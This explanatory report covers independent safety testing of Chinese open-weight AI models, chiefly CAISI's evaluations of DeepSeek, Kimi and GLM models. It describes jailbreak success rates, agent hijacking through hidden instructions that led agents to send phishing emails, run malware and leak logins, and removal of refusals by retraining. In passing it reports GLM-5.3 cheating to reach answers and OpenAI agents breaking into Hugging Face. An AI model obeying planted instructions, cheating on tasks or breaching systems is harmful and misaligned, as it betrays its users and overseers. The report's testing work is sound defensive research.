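# Independent safety testing of AI models built in rival countries

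## Who tests AI models and what access they need

Government institutes, non-profit groups and security firms test the safety of AI models independently of the companies that build them. They examine what a model can do, how easily someone could misuse it, and how it behaves in ordinary use. This is harder when the model comes from a rival country, because its developer usually has no duty to help a foreign tester and may prefer not to. Most published cases are American and British tests of Chinese models, and nearly all were possible only because the developer had let anyone download the model.

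Z.ai's coding model GLM-5.3 shows the practical problem. The Chinese company, formerly Zhipu AI, announced the model on 14 August 2026 and reported that it could find and confirm software flaws about as well as Mythos 5, which the US company Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations. CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reported that nobody had independently verified the scores behind this claim. Z.ai planned to release the model about two weeks later, using the time to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

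A tester in Washington or London who had only Z.ai's announcement of GLM-5.3 could do little more than read it. Anything further depended on how much access to the model Z.ai gave outsiders.

### Weights, services and safeguards

A model's abilities are stored in its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own computers and alter it. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but usually not its training data. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and everyone else uses the model through services the developer controls, such as a chat website, an app or an API (application programming interface). An API lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the developer's servers and receive the answers.

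Safeguards also come in two forms, and the difference matters for testing. Model-level safeguards are refusals and other safe behaviour that the developer trains into the weights, so they are included when someone downloads the model. System-level safeguards are filters, monitoring and account controls that stay on the developer's servers. Z.ai announced both for GLM-5.3. It said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and built systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. It also planned to restrict the most sensitive cyber functions to verified users.

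Someone who downloads a model's weights gets only the safeguards trained into the model, and can try to remove those too. In a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) put the cost of removing the safeguards from Z.ai's newest open-weight model at a few thousand dollars of computing.

### The testers

The main American tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which belongs to NIST, the standards agency of the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced its new name and purpose on 3 June 2025, in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). The U.S. Department of Commerce made CAISI the AI industry's primary point of contact in the federal government. CAISI makes voluntary agreements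 with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of risks to national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Its duties also include assessing "U.S. and adversary AI systems" and looking for security flaws, foreign influence and backdoors in the adversaries' products. (A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off.)

Seven weeks later, the U.S. federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) gave CAISI a more specific instruction. It told CAISI to study frontier models (the most capable ones) from China for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party talking points, and to publish its evaluations "as appropriate". On its own, that instruction covers only political content and lets CAISI withhold results. As the law firm Steptoe points out, the plan also calls for CAISI and the security agencies to conduct national-security evaluations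 together, on subjects that may include biosecurity and the use of foreign AI systems in the United States. CAISI has interpreted the plan broadly. Its September 2025 report on the Chinese developer DeepSeek cited the plan and covered ability and security as well as censorship.

CAISI can draw on experts from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health through a taskforce described in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. A draft bill from the House Science Committee (June 2026) would require a director to evaluate security measures against threats such as model tampering and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse.

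Britain's counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Its stated mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, wherever the AI comes from. UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff, claims priority access to top models, and shares its findings with allies. It does not publish everything it measures. Its first public analysis of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber ability, published in 2026, compared the results with internal evaluations of models from January to September 2025. The British and American institutes also test together. In July 2026 they published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

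"Rival" here mostly means China from the US government's point of view, though to the Chinese government the rival is the United States. The House Homeland Security Committee compares Chinese models with Huawei's network equipment and DJI's drones, which had spread widely in the United States before the government acted against them.

This framing gives CAISI a stake in the result. Lutnick greeted the DeepSeek report by saying "American AI dominates", and CAISI's duties include defending US interests abroad. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, an article on a later CAISI evaluation, said the centre probably has a political agenda. It also noted that an index from the independent firm Artificial Analysis showed a steadier gap between the two countries, while CAISI showed a widening one. This doesn't prove CAISI's measurements wrong, but it is a good reason to want somebody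 else to repeat them.

Several organisations ran their own tests of GLM-5.3. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September 2026, 34 days after the model was announced. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) published theirs twelve days later in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They work for Anthropic, which has a stake because it competes with Z.ai. The security firm Irregular also tested the model, as Pogorelec (2026) reported at the end of October in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation on 30 October, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Once a model's weights are public, testers don't need permission from the developer or CAISI.

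### Levels of access

The standard terms for access come from work on developers who invite evaluators in. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box access (sending prompts and reading the outputs), grey-box access (some view of the model's internals, plus the ability to train it further on the tester's own data) and white-box access (full view and full control). Someone testing a rival's model can rarely negotiate access and has to work with whatever the developer has made public, which in practice means one of five situations.

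**Documents only.** The tester has the announcement, perhaps a technical report, and the developer's own scores. These show which abilities and risks the developer says it measured, but not whether the scores are right, and there is reason for doubt. DeepSeek presented its V4 Pro model as roughly level with the US models Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but CAISI's tests placed it nearer the older GPT-5, according to The Decoder.

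A tester using a public chat service can see what an ordinary user would see, for instance whether the service will discuss a banned political subject. If it refuses, though, the tester cannot tell whether the refusal comes from the model's weights or from a filter in front of them. Someone who downloads the model gets it without the filter, so a reassuring result from the chat service may be very weak evidence of how the downloaded model will behave.

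With **API access**, a tester can use software to send the same task hundreds of times and connect the model to tools. The tester can then measure how often the model, as the developer serves it, completes the task, but not the model's full ability. Charnock and colleagues warn that safeguards on a commercial service can hide how much a model can do, and that limits on the number of requests may leave too few results for sound statistics. The developer can also replace the model behind the API, and then nobody can repeat the test on the old one.

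**Downloaded weights** let a tester do much more than a chat window does, provided the tester has the hardware. The model runs on the tester's own machines, the developer cannot watch or interrupt, and the version stays fixed. The tester can train the model to stop refusing requests and then measure how much it would help someone who had removed its safeguards, which cannot be done through a chat window. Charnock and colleagues regard such further training as especially valuable for open-weight models, because users can do the same. The tester can also examine activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes while producing an answer, and may find behaviour that prompts alone would miss.

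Testers cannot learn from a model's weights how well the developer's own service protects its users, because the download does not include the service's filters and monitoring. It usually lacks the training data too. Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of access, the highest of which combines white-box access with comprehensive information about training data, internal tests and safety measures. A downloaded Chinese model typically gives testers most of that access but little of the information, a combination that none of the three levels really covers.

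A developer can cooperate with testers before release by giving them an early version of the model. It may also turn off the model's filters, supply a variant without safety training, or share its internal results. Early testing can show whether the model has a dangerous ability while the developer can still fix or withhold it. A test of downloaded weights comes too late for that. But an early test cannot establish that the public will get the same model, since the developer may keep changing it until release.

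The five cannot be neatly ranked. A tester with downloaded weights can do things to a model that an invited evaluator with black-box access cannot, but the invited evaluator starts earlier and can ask the developer questions.

Even when governments are friendly, evaluators may not get enough time to test a model. CAISI and UK AISI have worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to find security problems in the companies' systems, and both companies made improvements as a result (CAISI, 2025). But Charnock and colleagues report that UK AISI and Apollo, an independent evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. They think that evaluators with three weeks or less can often find only the obvious vulnerabilities. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

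Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, on 16 June 2026, and CAISI finished its assessment 22 days later, on 8 July. Nobody could have cut the work short. In that narrow respect, the American institute had better access to a Chinese model than the British institute had to an American one. However, the weights were also available to everyone else during those 22 days.

### What a test can measure

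Capability is the simplest thing to measure. Testers set the model tasks and count how many it completes. A high score shows that the model can do the tasks, but a low one is ambiguous, because the model may have refused or the testers may have prompted it poorly. Bringing out a model's full ability is called elicitation, and much of the argument over test results is about whether testers did enough of it. The British and American institutes tested closed US models with system-level safeguards off for their comparison with Kimi K3, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Otherwise, a blocked request could have looked like a lack of skill. An outsider with an ordinary account cannot turn these safeguards off.

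Testers measure ease of misuse separately. They try jailbreaks and record how often these succeed. If the model works as an agent, carrying out tasks with tools such as a browser or an email account, they also test for agent hijacking by hiding instructions in a web page or message the agent will read and checking whether it abandons its user's task to follow them. The user is the victim of a hijacking, so a model can fail this test even if it refuses every harmful request from its user.

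A less capable model can still be easier to misuse, so a single "safety score" would blur the difference between capability and ease of misuse. Kimi K3 was well behind the leading US models at attacking computer systems, but it helped with the attacks without resistance. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also reports the two separately. It describes GLM-5.2 as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with mixed results on safeguards and security.

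Testers can also check how a model behaves when nobody is attacking it. They can give it ordinary work, read what it does, and count how often it repeats a government's version of events, or breaks its instructions and cheats to reach the right answer, as Irregular found GLM-5.3 doing. Backdoors are much harder to find, because a model that has one behaves normally until the trigger appears, and the tester does not know the trigger. Charnock and colleagues note that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding them. Access to the weights gives testers more ways to look, but a search that finds nothing does not show that the model has no backdoor.

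## Security, safeguard and censorship tests of downloaded Chinese models

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers. R1 performed about as well as leading American models, although it reportedly cost only about $6 million to train. On 31 January, researchers from the US company Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania published the results of their attempts to jailbreak it, and Fortune (2025) reported that R1 had failed every test.

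The researchers drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful behaviours in categories such as cybercrime and misinformation. An automated algorithm searched for a jailbreak for each request, and Cisco reported the share of requests for which it found one, known as the attack success rate. The team set each model's temperature (the amount of randomness in its answers) to zero to make the results reproducible. People helped to verify the jailbreaks. The assessment cost less than $50.

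R1's attack success rate was 100%. The rate was 26% for OpenAI's o1 and 36% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Capacity. The 50 items were harmful requests, and the algorithm supplied the jailbreaks, though Fortune described the items, somewhat inaccurately, as common jailbreak prompts. The 100% rate therefore means that a persistent attacker could get R1 to help with every request in the sample, but it doesn't show how often R1 would have helped without a jailbreak.

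The test is also weak evidence that Chinese models are worse than American ones. Futurism pointed out that Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from the US company Meta, had an attack success rate of 96%. With 50 requests, that means only two more attacks succeeded against R1 than against Llama. A result of 50 successes in 50 attempts is statistically compatible with a true rate above about 93%, so the two models may have been equally easy to jailbreak. A reader objecting under Cisco's post cited a rate of 86% for ChatGPT, a closed American product.

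Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's low-cost training methods, including its training in step-by-step reasoning, may have compromised R1's safety. Its own comparison doesn't support this well. OpenAI's o1, the only other reasoning model tested, had the lowest failure rate that Capacity reported, and Llama, which isn't a reasoning model, did almost as badly as R1. A simpler explanation is that DeepSeek put little effort into teaching R1 to refuse harmful requests.

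Cisco also sells a product, AI Defense, that uses a method similar to the one in its test, and it concluded that businesses need third-party guardrails. This commercial interest is more a reason for caution about Cisco's advice than about its count, and the security company Adversa AI also found R1 easy to jailbreak. More importantly, Cisco did not specify whether it ran R1 from downloaded weights or through an API. If it used DeepSeek's API, the result would reflect any filters on DeepSeek's servers as well as the model itself.

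### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

CAISI published a much larger comparison on 30 September 2025. It tested three DeepSeek models (R1, the updated R1-0528, and V3.1) against four US models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and open-weight gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). CAISI used 19 benchmarks, some public and some it had built privately with universities and federal agencies. Thirteen measured performance, and the best US model beat V3.1, DeepSeek's best, on almost all of them.

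DeepSeek did worse on security than on performance. CAISI set up the models as agents in a simulated environment and tried to hijack them. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely as those using US frontier models to follow malicious instructions. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and passed on users' login details.

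"Twelve times" is hard to interpret without the underlying rates. If US agents fail in 1% of attempts, a model that is 12 times as bad fails in 12%, which a company might be able to manage with other precautions. If US agents fail in 5%, the same ratio gives 60%, which is too high to connect the agent to an email account. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* gives one absolute figure: V3.1 produced phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts, and the leading US model in none.

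CAISI also sent the models overtly malicious requests with a common jailbreak. R1-0528 responded to 94% of them, compared with 8% for the US reference models. The 94% figure is slightly below Cisco's 100% for the original R1 but arguably more worrying, because Cisco's algorithm could search for a new jailbreak for each request, whereas CAISI used one that someone with little skill could copy.

In 2025, CAISI found that one US model was 35% cheaper on average than DeepSeek's best model at a similar level of performance. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, identified the US model as GPT-5-mini. In spring 2026, CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the only US model it considered close enough in price and ability. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than that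 of GPT-5.4 mini. The 2025 result is therefore outdated as evidence that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable US ones.

CAISI cited the spread of these models as a reason for concern. Downloads of DeepSeek models from model-sharing platforms had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025, and a company that builds a product on downloaded weights also takes on the model's weaknesses. According to Daily Security Review, the researchers called their findings preliminary and limited to the areas they had tested, though the announcement was worded much more confidently.

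### Tests for party narratives

In the last part of the 2025 evaluation, CAISI counted how often the models' answers repeated inaccurate or misleading narratives of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). DeepSeek's models did so four times as often as the US models, though the absolute rates were low. Ticong reported that V3.1 matched such narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3% for US models.

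The difference between languages was much larger in the next model CAISI examined. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025, and CAISI tested it the same month in English, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic. For each answer, CAISI calculated the percentage of the party's talking points on the subject that the model agreed with, then averaged the percentages. Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English, and CAISI described it as minimally censored in Spanish and Arabic. In Chinese it was about as censored as R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested.

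So a tester who asked only in English would have missed most of the effect. A company that uses this model to serve customers in both languages also gives its Chinese speakers noticeably different answers on these subjects than its English speakers.

CAISI added questions and talking points to the test between evaluating V3.1 and Kimi, and warned that the scores were not comparable. Kimi's 26% and V3.1's 12% therefore don't show that Chinese models became twice as censored within two months. "Censorship" is also a loose name for the score, which counts agreement with the party. A model that declined to discuss a subject would presumably score low, even though most people would call that censorship too.

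CAISI left political content out of its next two assessments of Chinese models. Its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered ability and cost, and its GLM-5.2 report covered ability, security and safeguards.

### How CAISI runs a downloaded model

CAISI describes its procedure most fully in the GLM-5.2 report. It downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, and ran the model on cloud servers it controlled. It did not use Z.ai's API or copies hosted by other companies, and it warned that tests through those services might give different results, especially for security and safeguards.

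A wrong setting can make a large model perform worse without producing an obvious error, so testers might report a weakness they caused themselves. CAISI therefore used the settings that Z.ai recommends. It also had to choose between two versions of the weights, one storing each number in 16 bits and the other in 8. The 8-bit version is cheaper to run but can be slightly less accurate. CAISI chose it because Z.ai appears to serve the same version to its customers.

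CAISI then checked its set-up by running GLM-5.2 on two public benchmarks, one of graduate-level science questions and one of competition mathematics. Its scores matched those Z.ai had published. CAISI also matched the developer's score for DeepSeek V4 Pro on the science benchmark. The scores should have been lower if CAISI had configured either model badly, or if the smaller version of GLM-5.2 had lost much of its ability.

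This is a good check for the capability results but is less useful for the safeguard results, because a model could answer science questions as well as the developer claims and still refuse more or fewer harmful requests than it does on the developer's service. CAISI could not run the same check on safeguards or hijacking because Z.ai had published no results for either.

CAISI does not download the weights of the closed US models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so it sends questions to the models through cloud services.

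### Where GLM-5.2 improved on earlier Chinese models

CAISI tests hijacking with HijackEval, its own private benchmark. The model works as an office assistant in a simulated workspace with invented emails, calendar entries and documents, any of which may contain an attacker's instructions. CAISI uses four malicious tasks and 31 publicly known attacks. It first finds the attack that works best on each model in practice scenarios, then measures how often that attack succeeds in new ones. A real attacker would also pick whatever works best on the target, and using new scenarios prevents a few chance successes in the practice scenarios from inflating the rate.

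The public attacks never hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI also used an automated system that keeps developing new attacks for a particular model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these attacks than the other open-weight models did, but fewer than the closed US models. The second test is probably better evidence of how GLM-5.2 would handle a determined attacker, because a developer can train a model to resist public attacks. But it is also more limited, with one malicious task, one hiding place for the attack and five runs per model. CAISI concluded only that GLM-5.2 was "probably" more robust than other open-weight models.

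The safeguard results varied with the type of request. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on a private set of 30 cyber requests, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. Jailbreaks that changed the answer often made it less detailed, so an attacker would have gained little from using one.

GLM-5.2 behaved quite differently when CAISI tested it as an agent. In ten tasks from ExploitBench, a public benchmark, the model received a known flaw in browser software and had to develop a working attack on it. CAISI counted how many steps each model took before it refused to continue or a filter stopped it. GLM-5.2 did not refuse any of the ten tasks. CAISI interpreted this to mean that the model's safeguards don't fully prevent help with cyber attacks when the request isn't openly malicious.

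GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models, but it answered many more than the US models and in more detail. CAISI scored whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct. A model that confidently gave wrong answers would therefore look dangerous on this test, even though it would be of little use to anyone trying to cause harm.

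GLM-5.2 did better on hijacking, jailbreaks and biology than the other recent Chinese models in the July 2026 report, including DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which went through the same tests. It probably also resists more than R1-0528, which had a 94% compliance rate less than a year earlier, but CAISI did not present the two results as coming from the same test, so the size of the improvement is unknown. These results show that Chinese open-weight models need not be easy to jailbreak, and that a developer can train a model to resist more than R1 did and still release its weights.

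All of these results come from prompting alone. Someone who has the weights can also alter the model to remove its refusals, so CAISI called its safeguard figures a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. But users have no reason to weaken a model's resistance to hijacking, so GLM-5.2's improvement there should benefit people who run it themselves.

### Why SaferAI found no refusals

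The safety non-profit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive cyber and dual-use biology (knowledge with both legitimate and harmful uses), and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark with it.

This result may be consistent with CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 refused most malicious cyber requests. Those requests stated a bad purpose. When CAISI gave the model technical tasks with no stated purpose, it also found no refusals in ten cases. Benchmark tasks usually don't state a purpose, and if SaferAI's cyber tasks didn't either, the two testers agree.

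British tests produced similar results. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that safeguards barely impeded the institute's cyber tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), but the testers easily got past those refusals.

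The biology results are harder to reconcile. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive questions than other Chinese models, which implies that it refused some, while SaferAI found no refusals. The most likely reason is that the questions differed. CAISI selected sensitive ones, and SaferAI's dual-use tasks may have included more questions that a biology student could reasonably ask. CAISI's questions are private, so outsiders can't check this explanation.

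The Next Web's account also leaves unclear whether SaferAI ran the weights itself or used Z.ai's API, where a filter could have affected the results.

The lack of refusals on technical tasks is the more important finding for anyone worried about cyber attacks. A model that refuses only when users announce a criminal purpose will stop few people besides the careless. But more refusals would also hinder security staff, who do much of the same work as attackers. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. A model that refused as often as Opus 4.7 did in SaferAI's test might have been no help. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos was not persuaded by this defensive argument, and told TechCrunch that the industry should not release dangerous capabilities openly because hospitals can't change their methods within a week as attackers can.

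### Were the comparisons fair?

In CAISI's safeguard and hijacking tests of July 2026, the US models ran with their developers' filters on. These included classifiers, separate programs that screen for dangerous subjects such as cyber attacks. GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 ran without any filters. CAISI disclosed this difference, explaining that each model should run as its users would get it and that a downloaded model comes without filters.

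That is a sensible way to find out which models are easiest to misuse in practice. It can't show whether Chinese developers are worse at training models to refuse, because only the US models had filters in addition to their training. The 2025 figures of 94% and 8% have the same problem if the US models' filters were also on in that test.

CAISI could have tested the effects of training separately from those of system-level safeguards. For the capability tests in the same report, it used versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with those safeguards switched off. Running the safeguard tests on those versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 would have let readers compare the effects of training alone, but CAISI reported no such results. It could also have tested the Chinese models behind their developers' filters, to compare both sides with safeguards on, but it did not test the Chinese companies'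 services.

Filters probably matter less for hijacking, because a classifier that looks for dangerous biology or malware is unlikely to flag an email telling an assistant to forward a password. If so, the hijacking results are a fairer comparison of the models themselves than the refusal results.

The choice of US models also affects the outcome. CAISI compared the Chinese models with models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which don't represent the whole American industry. In Cisco's test, Meta's Llama 3.1 did almost as badly as R1. More recently, The Next Web reported that the non-profit Far.ai had found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, each of which works for many different requests, in two closed US models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. CAISI's figures support the claim that the Chinese models it tested are easier to misuse than the leading OpenAI and Anthropic products, but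 not that they are easier to misuse than American models in general.

### The "adversary AI" label

Commerce Secretary Lutnick presented the DeepSeek evaluation as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI", a label that also featured prominently in South China Morning Post's *Tech war*. He said the evaluation showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". According to its website, CAISI's mission includes helping to ensure US "dominance" of international standards in its field. A reader in Beijing, or in a country deciding which models to buy, could reasonably doubt that an institute with that mission is neutral.

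CAISI's published methods remove much of that doubt. It committed to its set of benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 Pro in advance, so it could not drop the ones on which DeepSeek did well. It used the developers' recommended settings and reproduced their scores. For the mathematics tests of GLM-5.2, it used a special prompt from Z.ai, without which the model would have scored 5 to 10% lower.

CAISI also published results that don't support the Commerce Secretary's message. It reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than its closest US competitor on most benchmarks, that Kimi K2 Thinking was relatively uncensored in English, and that public attacks never hijacked GLM-5.2. None of these three reports uses the phrase "adversary AI", and all are more cautious in tone than the 2025 announcement.

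The political framing probably affects what CAISI measures more than it affects the results. The clearest example is the censorship test, which measures agreement with the Chinese government's talking points that CAISI judges inaccurate or misleading. CAISI used US models as the baseline and ran no equivalent test for narratives that favour the US government. A Chinese institute could build the reverse test and would probably find that American models scored worse. Neither test would be fraudulent, but each would detect bias toward only one government.

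The choice of figures also affects the headlines. "12 times more likely" and "four times as many" are accurate ratios, but they sound more dramatic than the underlying rates. For example, four times as many Chinese Communist Party narratives can mean that they appear in 12% of answers instead of 3%.

Other testers have reached the same conclusion as CAISI on misuse. Cisco found R1 easy to jailbreak eight months before CAISI reported on DeepSeek, and both SaferAI and the British institute met little or no resistance from GLM-5.2 on cyber tasks. None of them tested hijacking or political content, so CAISI's are the only results on those two subjects. Anyone can download the models and run their own tests, but HijackEval is private, so an outsider who got a different hijacking rate could not tell whether the difference came from the model or from the questions. CAISI could settle much of the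 argument by letting an institute from a third country run the benchmark.

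## Measuring how far Chinese models trail US models

Users can remove a downloaded model's refusals, so the harm they can do with it depends mainly on how capable it is. The most capable models have so far been closed American ones. Open-weight models, the best of which are now mostly Chinese, have reached the same level some months later. Several organisations have tried to measure this delay, known as the lag.

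AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders. While only closed models have a dangerous ability, their developers can watch for misuse, ban accounts and withdraw a model. Security staff with access to those models can also use them to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. Once an open-weight model catches up, attackers have the same ability, and the developer cannot recall downloaded copies.

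Anthropic deliberately gave defenders a head start of this kind in April 2026, when it offered its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected defenders because the model could build sophisticated attacks on software by itself. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The researchers think that models of similar ability became generally available with GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai released around the end of August. That would make the head start between four and five months, in which defenders had to both find and repair the flaws.

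A measured lag only shows how long ago a closed model first had the abilities that an open-weight model has now. Defenders would rather know how long open-weight models will take to match today's best closed ones. The past lag is a reasonable first guess, but AISI warned that it could not use its result to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump in cyber ability that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April.

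### From test scores to months

In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026, CAISI combined the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks into one ability score per model. Its method is based on item response theory, which exam designers use to work out how able each student is and how hard each question is from students' answers alone. CAISI treated the AI models as students and the benchmark tasks as questions.

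Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

A model whose ability (θ) equals a task's difficulty (δ) has a 50% chance of solving it. The chance rises towards 100% for easier tasks and falls towards zero for harder ones. CAISI estimates θ and δ from the test results by finding the values that best fit the models' successes and failures, so a task that only the strongest models solve gets a high difficulty.

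CAISI reports ability on a scale like chess Elo ratings, on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5's odds are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times as high. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. GPT-5.5's odds on the same task are about 14 to 1, which means it succeeds about 93% of the time.

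Easy tests make models look closer than they are, because the same 460-point gap produces a smaller difference in success rates when both models solve most tasks. If V4 Pro solves a task 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 61% of the time. If V4 Pro solves it 95% of the time, GPT-5.5's lead must be less than five percentage points.

CAISI converts the gap in points to months by comparing release dates. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was released about eight months earlier, so that is its lag. CAISI also drew a trend line through each country's successive best models, and the American line ran roughly eight months ahead of the Chinese one.

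V4 Pro's score has a margin of error of 28 points either way. American models gained roughly 460 points in the eight months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or nearly 60 points a month. An error of 28 points would therefore change the estimated lag by only about half a month, much less than a different choice of tests would.

The American gains were also uneven. Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026, scored 999, so more than half of the 460 points came in roughly the last two months. A lag measured in months doesn't show this acceleration. The commentator thezvi wrote in *On Kimi K3* that Moonshot AI's model was fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models, "but the months are denser now".

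### Two months or eight

DeepSeek's own benchmark results, which put V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, imply a lag of only about two months. CAISI added tests that DeepSeek had not reported. Two of these benchmarks have questions that are not public, so a model is unlikely to have trained on them.

In PortBench, which CAISI built itself, the model has to rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language, and hidden tests check whether the new version works. ARC-AGI-2, from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests abstract reasoning. CAISI used the benchmark's "semi-private" questions, which a limited number of outside parties may have seen.

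The table gives percentage scores from CAISI's reports on V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score on CTF-Archive, a set of hacking puzzles, from a subset of the tasks.

| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | Public | 71 | 46 | 32 | 39 |
| PortBench (software) | Private | 78 | 60 | 44 | 42 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Public | 81 | 79 | 74 | 75 |
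| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Semi-private | 79 | 63 | 46 | Not reported |
| FrontierScience (science) | Public | 79 | 72 | 74 | 75 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 96 | 91 | 90 | 91 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 100 | 92 | 97 | 99 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | Public | 96 | 95 | 96 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 99 | 94 | 96 | 98 |

V4 Pro did slightly better than Opus 4.6 on four of the five science and mathematics tests. It trailed by 16 points on PortBench and 17 points on ARC-AGI-2.

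DeepSeek may have trained V4 Pro on the public questions or on very similar material. Many AI companies buy training data for the benchmarks on which they are behind, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, a newsletter article on Z.ai's model. Memorised material can also help a model without anyone intending it. The security firm Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Pogorelec reports that memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, although in some it only supported a finding the model had already made. Cutting off a model's internet access doesn't stop it from using code it has memorised.

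American models have the same problem. Irregular had also seen closed models use memorised code, and Interconnects describes buying benchmark data as standard across many companies. In CAISI's results, the American model GPT-5.4 mini had almost the same profile as V4 Pro, scoring 73% on SWE-Bench Verified and 41% on PortBench, compared with 74% and 44% for V4 Pro. V4 Pro also trailed Opus 4.6 on CTF-Archive, which is public.

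So training on public questions probably explains only part of the difference. PortBench and CTF-Archive require a model to work through a long task with tools, and V4 Pro may be worse at that. The three mathematics contests are too easy to be informative. GPT-5.4 mini scored at least 90% on all of them, even though its overall ability score was only 749.

The disagreement between DeepSeek and CAISI is also partly about how well a single number can describe a model's abilities. CAISI's formula assumes that a more able model is more likely to solve each task. Opus 4.6 is 199 points ahead of V4 Pro, yet V4 Pro beat it on four tests. A scientist who wants help with physics problems could reasonably agree with DeepSeek that the two models are about equal. Someone worried about cyber attacks should look at the cyber results separately.

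### The British estimate for cyber ability

AISI published such a study in July 2026. It tested GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro on 70 narrow tasks, each requiring a specific skill such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. Eighteen were suitable for someone with technical training but little security experience, and eight normally required an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. (Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.)

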